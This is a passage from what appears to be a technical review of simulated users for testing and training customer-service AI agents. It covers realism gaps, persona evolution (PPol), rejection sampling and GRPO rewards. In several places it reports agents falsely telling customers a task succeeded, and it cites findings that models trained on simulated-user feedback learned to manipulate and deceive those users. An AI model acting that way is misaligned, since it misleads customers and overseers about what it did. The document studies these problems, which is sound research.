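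When Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the user, the agent's success rates were as close to its rates with real people as the rates for two groups of people were to each other, but the simulated user's style and reactions were far from human. A developer who checked only success rates would have judged the model an excellent substitute for real users. Matching success rates might be good enough for estimating an agent's score, but an agent in training also learns from the user's messages.

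Most of the general-purpose simulators were too easy on the agent. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% of those with simulated users. It did worse with all four models built specifically to imitate users or human conversation, including UserLM-8B. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following the role-play instructions, which fits those models' low scores on the index.

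Prompting a simulator with a plausible description of difficult customers can make it less realistic overall. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and frustration became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29. This was only one prompt on 50 tasks, so a different prompt might work better.

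In the survey, GPT-5.1 also rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-step scale, and its answers indicated much greater willingness to use the agent again. The database reward didn't match people's opinions either. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these disagreements may be due to their mistakes, since a customer can believe an agent that wrongly reports success, as Omar Davis's agent did. Others could be due to errors in the answer keys.

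The study may understate how messy real customers are. Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations that a GPT-5 judge approved, partly based on how well the participant followed the instructions. This probably removed some confused or careless behaviour. Participants were also playing a role, with none of their own money at stake. The error-reaction scores need particular caution because they count certain words and phrases in all of a user's messages, not just those that follow an agent's error.

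### Who the simulator represents badly

Developers can see part of the problem without recruiting anyone, by changing the simulator and keeping the agent. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 τ-bench retail tasks with four different models as the user. It solved 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that upgraded its simulator could easily mistake those 9 points for an improvement in its agent. (Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the tasks in training, which Seshadri and colleagues couldn't rule out.)

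They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in four countries. To choose the tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user, and took three tasks from each success level: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. One version of the Rossi task, which left out his name and his liking for detail, was at the 80% level. Each participant completed four tasks.

The American participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Most groups had about 40 people, but the group of AAVE speakers aged 55 and over had only 22. In the table, a higher calibration error means the simulated user is a worse stand-in for that group.

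| Participants | Agent's success (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| US, Standard American English, 55+ | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE, 55+ | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
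| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The agent performed worst for AAVE speakers, and tests with simulated users did the least to reveal its failures with this group. The difference in success rates between the two American groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. Because the study recruited participants by race and dialect together, it can't isolate the effect of wording. But the agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of AAVE speakers' tasks, compared with 25.2% of the other American group's, which suggests that it often misunderstood what AAVE speakers wanted.

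For the Americans as a whole, the calibration error was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved with the simulated user, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in 60% of simulated attempts. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderate ones. Chance probably explains some of this. An agent with a true success rate of 30% fails five times in a row about one time in six, so tasks picked for their zero score would tend to look easier on a second attempt, even with the same simulator. The comparison between groups is more reliable because every group drew on the same tasks and was compared with the same simulated scores.

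The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people. The user was at fault in 62.2% of the failures with people, typically because they were ambiguous, misunderstood something or only partly followed an instruction. A developer who studies only failures with simulated users will therefore spend much of their effort on the agent's tool calls and may never see the misunderstandings that an agent could have cleared up by asking a question.

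Seshadri and colleagues also tried to improve the match by changing the prompt, but the changes improved it for some groups and worsened it for others. Asking the simulator to be less polite reduced the calibration error for AAVE speakers, Indians and Kenyans, but increased it for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians. Giving the simulated user a typical first name and a home city reduced the error for Indians by 7.9 points and raised it for Kenyans by 8.6.

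### Exaggerated personalities and constant talk

Stress tests that vary a simulated user's personality assume that personality matters about as much in simulation as it does with real people. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 simulated conversations with a study of 290 people, using five scenarios in which the user and the AI have partly different goals. In two scenarios, a job candidate negotiates salary and start date with an AI hiring manager. In the other three, the AI has a reason to hide something. For example, an AI sales agent earns more if it doesn't mention that a product is unsuitable.

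The simulated users had high or low extraversion and agreeableness. The researchers also varied the AI's traits, such as warmth and transparency (showing the user some of its reasoning).

In the simulated hiring negotiations, the candidate's personality had the largest effects, and agreeable candidates got worse deals. The AI's own traits made little difference. With people, the AI's traits had the largest effects in all five scenarios, transparency above all. In the sales scenario, the effect of transparency even changed direction. It lowered the truthfulness score that a language model gave the simulated conversations, but raised the score for conversations with people. (The people themselves found the transparent AI less truthful.)

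Part of this contrast comes from the design. The simulated users were instructed to have extreme personalities, whereas only 25 of the 290 people scored low on agreeableness. With so little variation, agreeableness could hardly have shown a large effect among the people. The statistical method also provides no significance tests for individual effects. These results are a good reason to distrust a simulated personality effect until someone has checked it with people, but they don't show how much the simulation exaggerates it.

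*Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users can get the differences between personas about right while getting the overall level of behaviour badly wrong. In its cooking game, a user prepares a dish while an AI assistant watches and gives advice. Among the 45 people who played, those who wanted step-by-step help asked for guidance in 47.9% of their messages, and those who wanted few interruptions did so in 20.8%. For simulated users with the same preferences, the figures were 44.1% and 17.9%.

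People sent 0.39 messages per 100 ticks of the game's clock, while simulated users sent 16.10. The 16.10 figure excludes periods when a test script controlled the simulated user's actions. When all time is counted for both groups, simulated users sent 11.70 messages per 100 ticks, still 30 times the human rate. Simulated users replied to 79% of the assistant's messages within ten ticks, while people replied to 2%.

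Zheng and colleagues suggest that simulated users talk so much because the program keeps prompting them to consider whether to speak. The real people also had to type their messages on the same keyboard they used to control the cook, so the difference might be smaller with a voice assistant.

The choice of simulator mattered even more in this game than in the retail tasks. The same assistant helped users finish in time in 28.9% of episodes when Gemini 3.1 Pro played the user, but in only 2.2% when Qwen3.8-27B did. Qwen used nearly twice as many words, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that it had trouble following the complicated instructions for playing a user.

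### Artefacts and the wrong lessons they could teach

These four studies document the following simulator artefacts. The lessons an agent might learn from these artefacts are predictions, because none of the studies tested whether a trained agent had learned them.

- Excessive cooperation. GPT-4o changed strategy or offered an alternative in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people, who were more likely to complain. An agent could learn to leave recovery to the user instead of admitting a mistake and fixing it.
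- Early disclosure. On the 50 tasks used to test the persona prompt, GPT-5-mini with its ordinary prompt put 43% of its words into its first two messages, and people put in 32%. An agent could learn to act on the opening request without asking what else the user needs. That habit would have cost Rossi his thermostat.
- Uniform phrasing. If every simulated customer confirms in a complete, polite sentence, an agent could learn to depend on that wording and then mishandle a bare "ok", a sentence fragment or an unfamiliar dialect.
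- Misplaced doubt. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate, even when its instructions were clear. An agent could learn to ignore "I'm not sure", although a person who writes this may really not know which order to return.
- Misplaced certainty. UserLM-8B used expressions of certainty in 10.6% of its messages, and people in 1.0%. This could teach an agent that a user's confidence says nothing about whether a claim needs checking.
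- Precise instruction-following. Simulated users cause a smaller share of the failures than people do. An agent could learn to skip the step of reading a request back to the customer, because it would rarely catch anything in training.
- Constant replies. An agent could learn to ask one question after another, or to wait for an answer before acting, when most people in the cooking game wouldn't have replied.
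- Narration. In the cooking game, 23.8% of simulated messages described what the user was about to do, compared with 1.3% of people's. An assistant could learn to rely on these announcements instead of watching the pan.
- Exaggerated personality. An agent could learn to sort users into types and change its strategy for each, while neglecting its own conduct, which had more effect on the people in the negotiation study.
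- Generous ratings. If the simulator's opinion serves as the reward, an agent could settle into a manner that language models rate as human and people find robotic.

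## Fine-tuning agents on stress-test conversations

The simplest way to train an agent on its stress tests is rejection sampling. The developer runs the agent with varied simulated users, discards every conversation with a reward of 0, and fine-tunes the agent on the rest. If the agent asks a vague customer the right question in one conversation out of five, training on that conversation makes it more likely to ask that question again, and nobody has to write examples by hand. But the agent gets no examples from the users it always fails with, who are the ones the stress test was meant to help with.

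### What the success filter discards

Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, shows how large this effect could be. According to *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), it solved 65% of 40 τ²-bench retail tasks with the ordinary simulated user, but only about 18% with users who showed one of the four τ-Trait traits. Suppose a developer ran 100 conversations with each kind of user and kept the successes. The training set would contain 65 ordinary conversations and 18 difficult ones, so the difficult users' share would fall from half to 22%. In general, if user type i accounts for a fraction w_i of the conversations and the agent succeeds with it at a rate s_i, its share of the training set is

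share_i = w_i s_i / Σ_j w_j s_j

The filter probably also favours the milder conversations with each type of user. For example, the impatient users from Shim and colleagues get angrier as failures add up, so an agent trained only on successes would see fewer outbursts in training than in testing.

The effect is easiest to measure in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. *DART-Math* (2024) examined a training set built by keeping only correct solutions, and found that this filtering had removed more than half of the hardest problems. The models could solve most hard problems with enough attempts, since they eventually found the correct answer to over 99% of a test set.

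An obvious remedy is to make more attempts where success is rare. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026), also on mathematics, gives problems 2 attempts, then 10, then 100 as it narrows down to the hardest. This would take much more computation with conversations, because each attempt involves two models and many tool calls. More attempts would also help little if the simulated user makes the task impossible. For example, if a customer never gives an order number, a hundred conversations will produce either no successes or a few in which the agent guessed the number.

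Failed conversations can contain good work. An agent might calm a sceptical customer and find a missing booking, then enter the wrong cabin class in the last tool call. A filter that keeps only successful conversations discards all of it. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a computer's command line, warns that such filtering can remove the examples an agent needs to learn to diagnose problems and adapt. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a filter that keeps unfinished attempts if the agent responded sensibly to what it observed, and drops successes that relied on leaked answers or on getting around the rules.

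*ClawTrack* (2026) deals with lucky successes by requiring both a correct outcome and an average step score of at least 0.65. Some of its conversations come from τ-bench. A filter like this could catch policy violations that the database check misses, but it would leave even fewer conversations with difficult users.

### How PPol evolves its simulated users

Persona Policies (PPol), the method in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, adds text to the user simulator's prompt, aiming to produce varied and human-like users. A Python program generates the text, and an evolutionary search improves the program. PPol then trains an agent on the successful conversations with these users.

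To create personas, the program has a language model read the task and propose N people at once, so that it can make them different from each other. Each person has a short description and a yes-or-no setting for every trait. The model then expands each persona into 150 to 250 words of instructions on how that person would talk in this task.

The search starts from four traits: terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity. In each round, the program writes personas for five training tasks, and the resulting users hold complete conversations with a fixed agent. One language model call compares the most and least human-like conversations and writes a critique. Another uses the critique to edit the program, which can mean rewriting its prompts or replacing its traits. N, the number of personas per task, grows from 5 to 8 to 10, so a round takes 25 to 50 conversations, and the search runs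 for at most 70 rounds. The search keeps the best program at each of many combinations of human-likeness and coverage, so it doesn't lose an unusual program just because another has a higher total score.

The simulated users' traits became more concrete as the programs evolved. In one evolved program, the traits are sending messages in fragments, giving one piece of information at a time, typing as if on a phone, ignoring parts of the agent's message, and showing stress from outside the conversation.

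### Scoring the users

The researchers reduce the user's side of each conversation to 19 numbers so they can compare simulated users with people. These numbers follow the four dimensions that Zhou and colleagues used, and most are counts of words or phrases.

| Dimension | Features |
|---|---|
| Communication style (8) | Words per message; share of very short messages; politeness; formality; acknowledgements; variation in message length; repetition; talking like the agent |
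| Information disclosure (3) | Share of identifiers given in the first message; identifiers per message; length of the first message |
| Clarification (5) | Uncertainty; certainty; pushback; requests for clarification; other questions |
| Error reaction (3) | Emotional expressions; accusations; changes of strategy |

For the customer-service tasks, they then trained a classifier to tell the 495 human conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected from conversations with the base simulator (the benchmark's own simulated user, with no persona added). The classifier is a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. It was right 92 to 99% of the time on tasks it hadn't seen. A set of n conversations gets the average of the classifier's probabilities:

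human-likeness = (1/n) Σ_e p(human | f_e)

Here f_e is the list of 19 numbers for conversation e.

An unrealistic persona could easily do well on this score alone. The classifier was trained on only two kinds of user, people and the base simulator, so it may label any user as human if it differs from the base simulator in the right direction. It also relies heavily on message length. For retail conversations with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the user, three features that measure length or its variation account for about two-thirds of the classifier's decisions, by the standard measure of feature importance. A persona that sent only one-word messages might therefore score well, even though real customers don't write that way.

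The coverage score guards against this by measuring distances between conversations. The researchers treat each list of 19 numbers as a point in space. For every human point they find the nearest simulated one, for every simulated point the nearest human one, and they average the distances in each direction:

error = average distance from a human to the nearest simulated user + average distance from a simulated user to the nearest human

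coverage = 1 − error / (2d), or 0 if that is negative

The number d is the average distance between two human points, so the score takes into account how much people differ from each other.

Suppose the only feature were words per message, and three people averaged 4, 10 and 16 words. The distances between them are 6, 6 and 12, so d is 8. If all the simulated users wrote 10 words per message, they would match one person exactly, but the other two people would be 6 words away from their nearest match. The error would be 4 and the coverage 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. Simulated users at 4, 10 and 16 words would give a coverage of 1. If all the simulated users wrote 40 words per message, the coverage would be 0, regardless of the classifier's output.

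The search maximises a weighted average of the two scores, with more weight on coverage as N grows. If a program starts behaving strangely to score better with the classifier, it moves away from the human points and its coverage score falls. But both scores use the same 19 features, so neither detects strange behaviour that those features don't measure.

The next table gives the results on held-out retail tasks with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the simulator. Combined is the plain average of the two scores.

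| User | Human-likeness | Coverage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.956 | 0.614 | 0.785 |
| Base simulator | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.122 |
| Personas from a single prompt | 0.283 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| PPol before evolution | 0.394 | 0.213 | 0.303 |
| PPol after evolution | 0.657 | 0.608 | 0.633 |

Most of the improvement came from the search, since the unevolved program did little better than a single prompt. PPol's coverage almost equals that of people, but the comparison favours PPol because it had ten conversations per task and the people had three. Having more conversations makes it easier for at least one to be close to each human's.

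Sixteen annotators also read 87 retail conversations without knowing who had played the customer. They judged PPol's users to be human 80.4% of the time, and the base simulator's 46.5% of the time. The instructions may have helped PPol, because they came close to describing how its users differ from the base simulator's. Annotators were told that people may write casually and be vague, emotional or inconsistent, while bots may be too cooperative, formal or polished.

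### Realistic friction or a changed task?

PPol is supposed to change how users talk without changing their goals, but the published personas for one retail task show that it doesn't always do so. The customer, Yusuf Hernandez, wants to exchange a fleece jacket for a red one with a half zip and change his default address to one in Washington that he would rather not type out.

In one persona, the customer is a frustrated retired teacher who is instructed to "forget" the half zip and misspell his email address. The classifier scored this simulated user 0.975 for human-likeness. Real customers do mistype their addresses, and a good agent would ask for another way to find the account. But if the half zip never comes up, no agent can make the exchange that the answer key requires.

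The trait settings also poorly predict how the simulated user behaves. For a meticulous legal clerk, the program switched off all five traits, including withholding information, but then wrote instructions that make withholding information his primary goal. Two personas with all five traits switched on scored 0.835 and 0.04 for human-likeness.

The success filter is useful when a persona makes the task impossible, because the failed conversation never reaches the training set. In a stress test, the same failure would count against the agent.

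### Does training on PPol conversations help?

The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune two versions of Gemma-4-31B. They trained one on successful conversations with the base simulator and the other on a mixture of these and successful PPol conversations. Both runs used the same settings and the same number of updates, fewer than 50. Gemma-4-31B also played the agent in PPol's conversations, so the model was probably trained on its own successful conversations.

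They then tested both versions and the original model on 40 retail tasks held out from training. The difficult users had the τ-Trait traits, but the researchers produced these traits by prompting the simulator instead of steering its activations. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 40.

| Training | Base simulator | Sceptical | Incoherent | Impatient | Confused | Average with difficult users |
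|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 18.1% |
| Base simulator only | 27 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 11 | 21.3% |
| Base simulator and PPol | 30 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 16 | 25.0% |

Adding PPol conversations raised the success rate with the base simulator from 0.675 to 0.750, and with the difficult users from 0.213 to 0.250. So practice with awkward users didn't make the agent worse with easy ones. But the gain with difficult users amounts to six more successes out of 160 conversations, five of them with confused users. Results with impatient and incoherent users didn't change. The researchers point out that confused users keep second-guessing what was said earlier, which PPol's users often do and the base simulator rarely does. This plausibly explains the gain, and suggests that the agent learned to handle second-guessing more than difficult users in general.

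Success with the difficult users remained very low after training. The untrained agent lost 72% of its success rate with them, far more than any agent He and colleagues tested lost on average with steered users. Some of the prompted users may have made their tasks impossible, in which case no training could have helped with those tasks.

The airline results are weaker still. Each of the three agents solved 65% of the 20 tasks with the base simulator. With difficult users, the paper reports an average of 40.0% for the agent trained on the base simulator alone and 41.3% for the one also trained with PPol. But the mean of the four scores behind the 40.0% figure is only 33.8%, so either the reported average or one of the scores is a misprint. PPol added about one point if the reported average is correct, or more than seven if the scores are.

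The appendix also reports results for the two domains combined. Both agents score 65.0% with the base simulator, while with difficult users PPol averages 34.1% and the other agent 31.7%. Combining the separate base-simulator results would give 71.7% for PPol and 66.7% for the other agent, so the appendix's combined figures presumably come from other runs. If so, PPol's advantage with the base simulator disappeared when the researchers repeated the test.

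*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* attributes the gains to user diversity on the grounds that everything else was matched. That is mostly fair, but an equal number of updates doesn't guarantee an equal amount of text, and the success filter may have left the two training sets with different tasks. The researchers also didn't train an agent on personas from a single prompt, so their comparison can't show whether the evolutionary search mattered for training or whether any varied set of users would have done as well.

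### The test with people

Thirty-six people then talked to the agents in 239 chats, 116 with the baseline agent and 123 with the one trained on PPol conversations. Because participants who read a full benchmark instruction tend to paste all of it into their first message, the study platform revealed the task gradually through cards. At each turn, a language model used the agent's latest message to suggest two directions for the participant's reply, one cooperative and one resistant. When the agent asked for a zip code, for example, one card might suggest giving it and the other asking why the agent needed it. Participants always typed their own replies.

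The PPol-trained agent succeeded in 36.4% of its chats, compared with 29.5% for the baseline agent. It also took fewer unwanted actions, though its conversations were longer.

The paper's abstract describes this as a 23% improvement in task success, which is a relative gain. Success rose by 6.9 percentage points, from 29.5% to 36.4%, or about one extra success in every 14 or 15 chats.

The paper also reports an odds ratio of 2.06. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The raw rates give odds of 0.418 for the baseline and 0.572 for the PPol-trained agent, a ratio of only 1.37. The 2.06 comes from a stratified analysis, which compares the agents within each task before combining the results.

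Both figures can be correct. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of chats on an easy task and 5% on a hard one, and training doubles the odds of success on each. The success rates become 88.9% and 9.5%. If both tasks have the same number of chats, the overall rate rises from 42.5% to 49.2%, and the odds ratio calculated from those two totals is only 1.31. Combining tasks of different difficulty shrinks the ratio even when training raises the odds by the same factor on all of them. The raw ratio would also be too low if the PPol-trained agent happened to get harder tasks.

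The stratified figure is better for comparing the agents because it adjusts for the tasks they faced. It doesn't mean people were twice as likely to succeed, though, and the raw rates are a better guide to how many more customers the agent served.

Neither the paper nor its appendix gives a confidence interval or significance test for either figure. If the chats are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference in success runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 19. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each participant held six or seven chats on average and some people are easier to serve than others.

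The cards also make the result harder to interpret, because every menu contained an option to doubt, withhold or push back, and PPol's personas do much the same. The participants may have behaved more like the simulated users in the agent's PPol training than customers on a real website would. These options may also help explain why success was so low compared with the base simulator, with which the untrained model solved 65% of the test tasks in both domains. Still, the participants chose their own words and could ignore the cards, so this is a harder test of PPol than another set of prompted users. The result is encouraging, but it is also compatible with PPol having no effect.

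### Other attempts with difficult users

Shim and colleagues found larger gains with smaller models. They first fine-tuned three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on successful MultiWOZ conversations between GPT-4.1-mini and a cooperative user. With cooperative users, success rates rose from mostly below 4% to over 90%. They rose less with difficult users, and the fine-tuned models made some errors more often than models without fine-tuning. When users requested unavailable services, the fine-tuned agents repeatedly looked up the same tool documentation, and when users sent incomplete messages, the agents invented tool parameters.

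They then fine-tuned one of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, on conversations with the difficult users as well. The table gives its success rates as percentages.

| Training users | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Tangential | Impatient | Incomplete | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative only | 91.6 | 61.2 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 73.0 | 78.8 |
| Difficult users in equal parts | 93.5 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 89.6 | 78.4 | 86.9 |
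| More incomplete messages | 91.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 87.6 | 82.3 | 86.6 |

More than half of the total gain came from requests for unavailable services. A cooperative user never asks for something the tools can't do, so an agent trained only on such users has no example of declining a request and carrying on with the booking. A few such examples may be enough. Increasing the share of incomplete messages helped the agent handle them but lowered its scores with most other users by one or two points, so the average barely changed.

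The success filter probably removed fewer difficult conversations here than it would have with Gemma. GPT-4.1-mini completed 88 to 91% of the MultiWOZ tasks with each kind of difficult user, so if it supplied the difficult examples too, few would have been lost. A developer whose agent fails most of its stress tests could also use a stronger teacher, if one exists. The main weakness of the experiment is that the same kind of simulator produced both the training and the test conversations. The agent may have learned the particular ways the simulator's modules cut off sentences or make complaints, and Shim and colleagues didn't test it with people.

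Preference training can make use of failed conversations. It trains the model on pairs of continuations, making the better one in each pair more likely relative to the worse. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, built 161 such pairs from the points where successful and unsuccessful τ²-bench conversations diverged. Training on them raised the average reward over 375 tasks from 0.338 to 0.355, with most of the gain in airline and retail. The experiment used ordinary simulated users, so it doesn't show whether the method would help with difficult ones. The method would still need a good continuation for each pair, which an agent that always fails with a certain user can't supply.

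The results from reinforcement learning are less favourable. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that training with simulated users who leave out information did not help.

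## Reinforcement learning with a simulated user in the loop

Reinforcement learning can use the failed conversations that rejection sampling throws away, because it compares them with successes on the same task.

### One training step

A training step begins with a batch of tasks, each with its own simulated user. The agent attempts each task several times from the same starting point, while the simulator and the tools respond live. Zhao and colleagues used 32 tasks per batch and eight attempts per task.

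Once the conversations end, a program or a judge gives each one a reward r_i. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, turns the rewards into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean and standard deviation come from the group, which is all the conversations on the same task. A positive advantage means the conversation went better than the agent's average on that task.

Suppose the agent makes both of Rossi's exchanges in three of eight conversations, and receives a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each success gets an advantage of +1.29 and each failure gets −0.77. If only one conversation had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a success has a larger effect on the agent's training when successes are rare.

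If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. Users with whom the agent always fails are therefore as much of a problem here as in rejection sampling, though users with whom it sometimes succeeds are less of a problem. Gemma solved about 18% of tasks with difficult users. If it had that chance of success on every task, about 80% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success. The real share would be lower, because some tasks are nearly hopeless and others fairly easy.

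The update then changes the agent's weights to increase

(1/N) Σ_ℓ min(ρ_ℓ A_ℓ, clip(ρ_ℓ, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_ℓ) − β KL

Here ℓ runs over the N tokens that the agent wrote, and A_ℓ is the advantage of the conversation that contains the token. The ratio ρ_ℓ is the token's probability under the updated agent divided by its probability under the agent that held the conversation. With ε = 0.2, making a token more likely in a conversation with a positive advantage stops increasing the objective once the token's probability has risen by 20%. The KL term measures how much the agent differs from its starting version, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Both limits stop a few lucky conversations from changing the agent too much.

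The sum excludes the customer's messages and the tool results, even though they are interleaved with the agent's text in one long sequence. A mask assigns 1 to each token the agent wrote and 0 to every other token, so only the agent's tokens count toward the loss. Without the mask, training on a successful Rossi conversation would also make the agent more likely to write the customer's "yes, go ahead" itself, when that approval must come from the customer.

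The mask does not prevent the agent from learning replies that work only on the simulator, though, because the agent still reads the masked words before each choice.

### One persona per group

A group's average is a fair standard only if its conversations were equally hard. In τ-bench they roughly are, because each task has one fixed customer. Adding personas to make the users more varied can change that. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for this in its appendix on personas, which is that all conversations in a group get the same persona and the persona changes only between groups.

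For example, an agent might have four conversations on the same task, two with patient users and two with impatient ones, and reply equally well in all of them. A judge might still give the conversations with patient users 8 out of 10 and the others 4. If all four scores are treated as one group, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 2, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update would then discourage the agent's replies to impatient users, even though they were just as good. If the conversations are grouped by type of user, each score equals its group's mean, so all four advantages are zero.

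Mixing personas can also teach the agent the opposite of what it should learn. Suppose the better of two replies to an impatient user scores 5 and the other scores 3. In the mixed group, these scores become −0.47 and −1.41, so training makes both replies less likely. In a group of their own, they become +1 and −1, so training makes the better reply more likely.

Suh and colleagues draw each group's persona at random from a small pool, which contains a default user and others modelled on the four difficult behaviours from Shim and colleagues. Luck still varies between conversations in the same group. One simulated Rossi may name both items at once while another mentions only the keyboard, and the agent then gets credit for the first user's helpfulness. With five or eight conversations per group, this adds a lot of noise, which averages out only over many groups.

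### What to reward

The advantage formula accepts any reward, so a developer has to decide what counts as a good conversation. For customer service, the obvious basis for the reward is the final state of the database. Zhao and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. They argue that an agent can't earn this reward just by formatting its tool calls correctly. They dropped τ-bench's second factor, which checks whether the agent told the user the required information, because they found it interfered with learning correct tool use.

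But the database is the same whether the agent asked Rossi for his zip code once or five times, so an agent that annoys the customer and then makes the right exchange gets the full reward. Without the second factor, an agent that issues a refund and never mentions the amount also gets the full reward.

A developer can also reward the agent at each turn for a correct change to the state. The agent then gets feedback even from conversations that eventually fail, which should help on long tasks. But it can also be rewarded for an action that makes the task fail. In the Rossi conversation, Rossi did want the keyboard exchanged, so the agent could easily have been rewarded for that call, even though it made the thermostat exchange impossible. Asking whether he wanted anything else would have saved the task, but the agent would have received no reward for asking because the question changes no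 record.

Developers can reward an agent's questions separately from its final choice. In the travel-booking environment in *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the agent gets 0.2 for a question about the user's preferences, 0.2 for a successful search, and 1 for choosing the best option. This encourages the agent to ask questions, but developers must set the relative rewards in advance. Here, five good questions earn as much as choosing the best option.

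Many conversations, such as those where a user wants help with a blog post, have no correct final state. For these, Suh and colleagues used two language models as judges. Each judge scored the assistant from 0 to 10 based on how well it served the user's intent and how useful and clear it was, and the reward was the average of the two scores. The judges were given the user's intent, but the assistant had to infer it from the conversation.

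A judge can penalize rudeness and repetition, but it may reward things that users don't care about, such as length. Suh and colleagues therefore tested their assistants with different judges from those used in training. One trained assistant's judge score rose by 20 points out of 100, but people in the study didn't prefer it to the untrained assistant. The researchers attribute this to the simulator, not the judges. In customer service, a judge that reads only the messages can also miss false claims, such as the agent's statement to Omar Davis that his flight was now in economy.

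Finally, the simulated user can provide the reward. In another of Qian and colleagues' environments, the agent argues against a claim that the simulated user strongly agrees with. After each argument, the user states its position on a seven-level scale, and the agent earns a sixth of a point for every level the user moves. Getting the user to "neutral" earns half a point, whether or not the arguments were true.

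Training with a simulated user in the loop is the most direct way to punish an agent for annoying the user, but it works only if the simulator reacts as a person would. The agent is also trained to please or sway the same model it talks to, so it can earn reward by exploiting any weakness in that model. Suh and colleagues cite Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), who found that models optimized for simulated users' feedback learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Simulated users also can't see the database, so an agent might get the highest rating for falsely reporting success.

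For an agent with tools, it therefore seems safer to require the correct final state first and use a judge's or user's opinion only to rank the conversations that reach it. A polite conversation that ends with the wrong booking would then get no reward, although the agent would again get no signal from tasks it never completes. ClawTrack uses a similar pair of conditions to select conversations for fine-tuning.

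### Training on the final result alone

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o simulated the user, and the tools ran on real databases. They first fine-tuned the models on their synthetic conversations, which they call the cold start, and then ran 25 passes of GRPO over 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. In testing, GPT-4.1 simulated the user, and they averaged the results of four runs. The table shows the largest model's success rates in per cent, with results for training without the cold start in the third column.

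| Benchmark | Original model | Cold start only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | 47.6 | 58.9 | – | 72.6 |
| τ-bench airline | 18.5 | 36.0 | – | 46.5 |
| τ²-bench retail | 50.2 | 58.2 | 61.6 | 67.3 |
| τ²-bench airline | 23.5 | 31.1 | 41.0 | 45.4 |
| τ²-bench telecom | 24.8 | 19.3 | 28.1 | 28.3 |
| Berkeley leaderboard, multi-turn | 19.6 | 26.0 | 19.3 | 28.4 |
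| ACEBench Agent | 72.5 | 76.6 | – | 82.5 |

The gains in retail and airline are large, but the agent was probably trained on the test tasks. Zhao and colleagues trained on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, the same numbers as in τ-bench's test set. τ²-bench keeps both domains, so its retail and airline scores aren't a reliable check either.

Telecom is a better test, because the training included no telecom tasks and the user there has tools too. The finished agent solved 28.3% of these tasks, 9 points more than after the cold start but only 3.5 more than the original model. Much of what Zhao and colleagues describe as generalization was therefore recovery from damage caused by their own fine-tuning. The smaller models gained about as much over their originals, 2.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.5 for the 14-billion-parameter model. On the Berkeley leaderboard, reinforcement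 learning without the cold start didn't help.

The training curves suggest that the agent became more reliable on the tasks it practised. The share of tasks on which all eight attempts succeeded rose, and the share on which all eight failed fell. Conversations grew longer at first, then levelled off at 21 to 23 turns. Response length hardly changed, so the agent didn't improve by writing longer responses.

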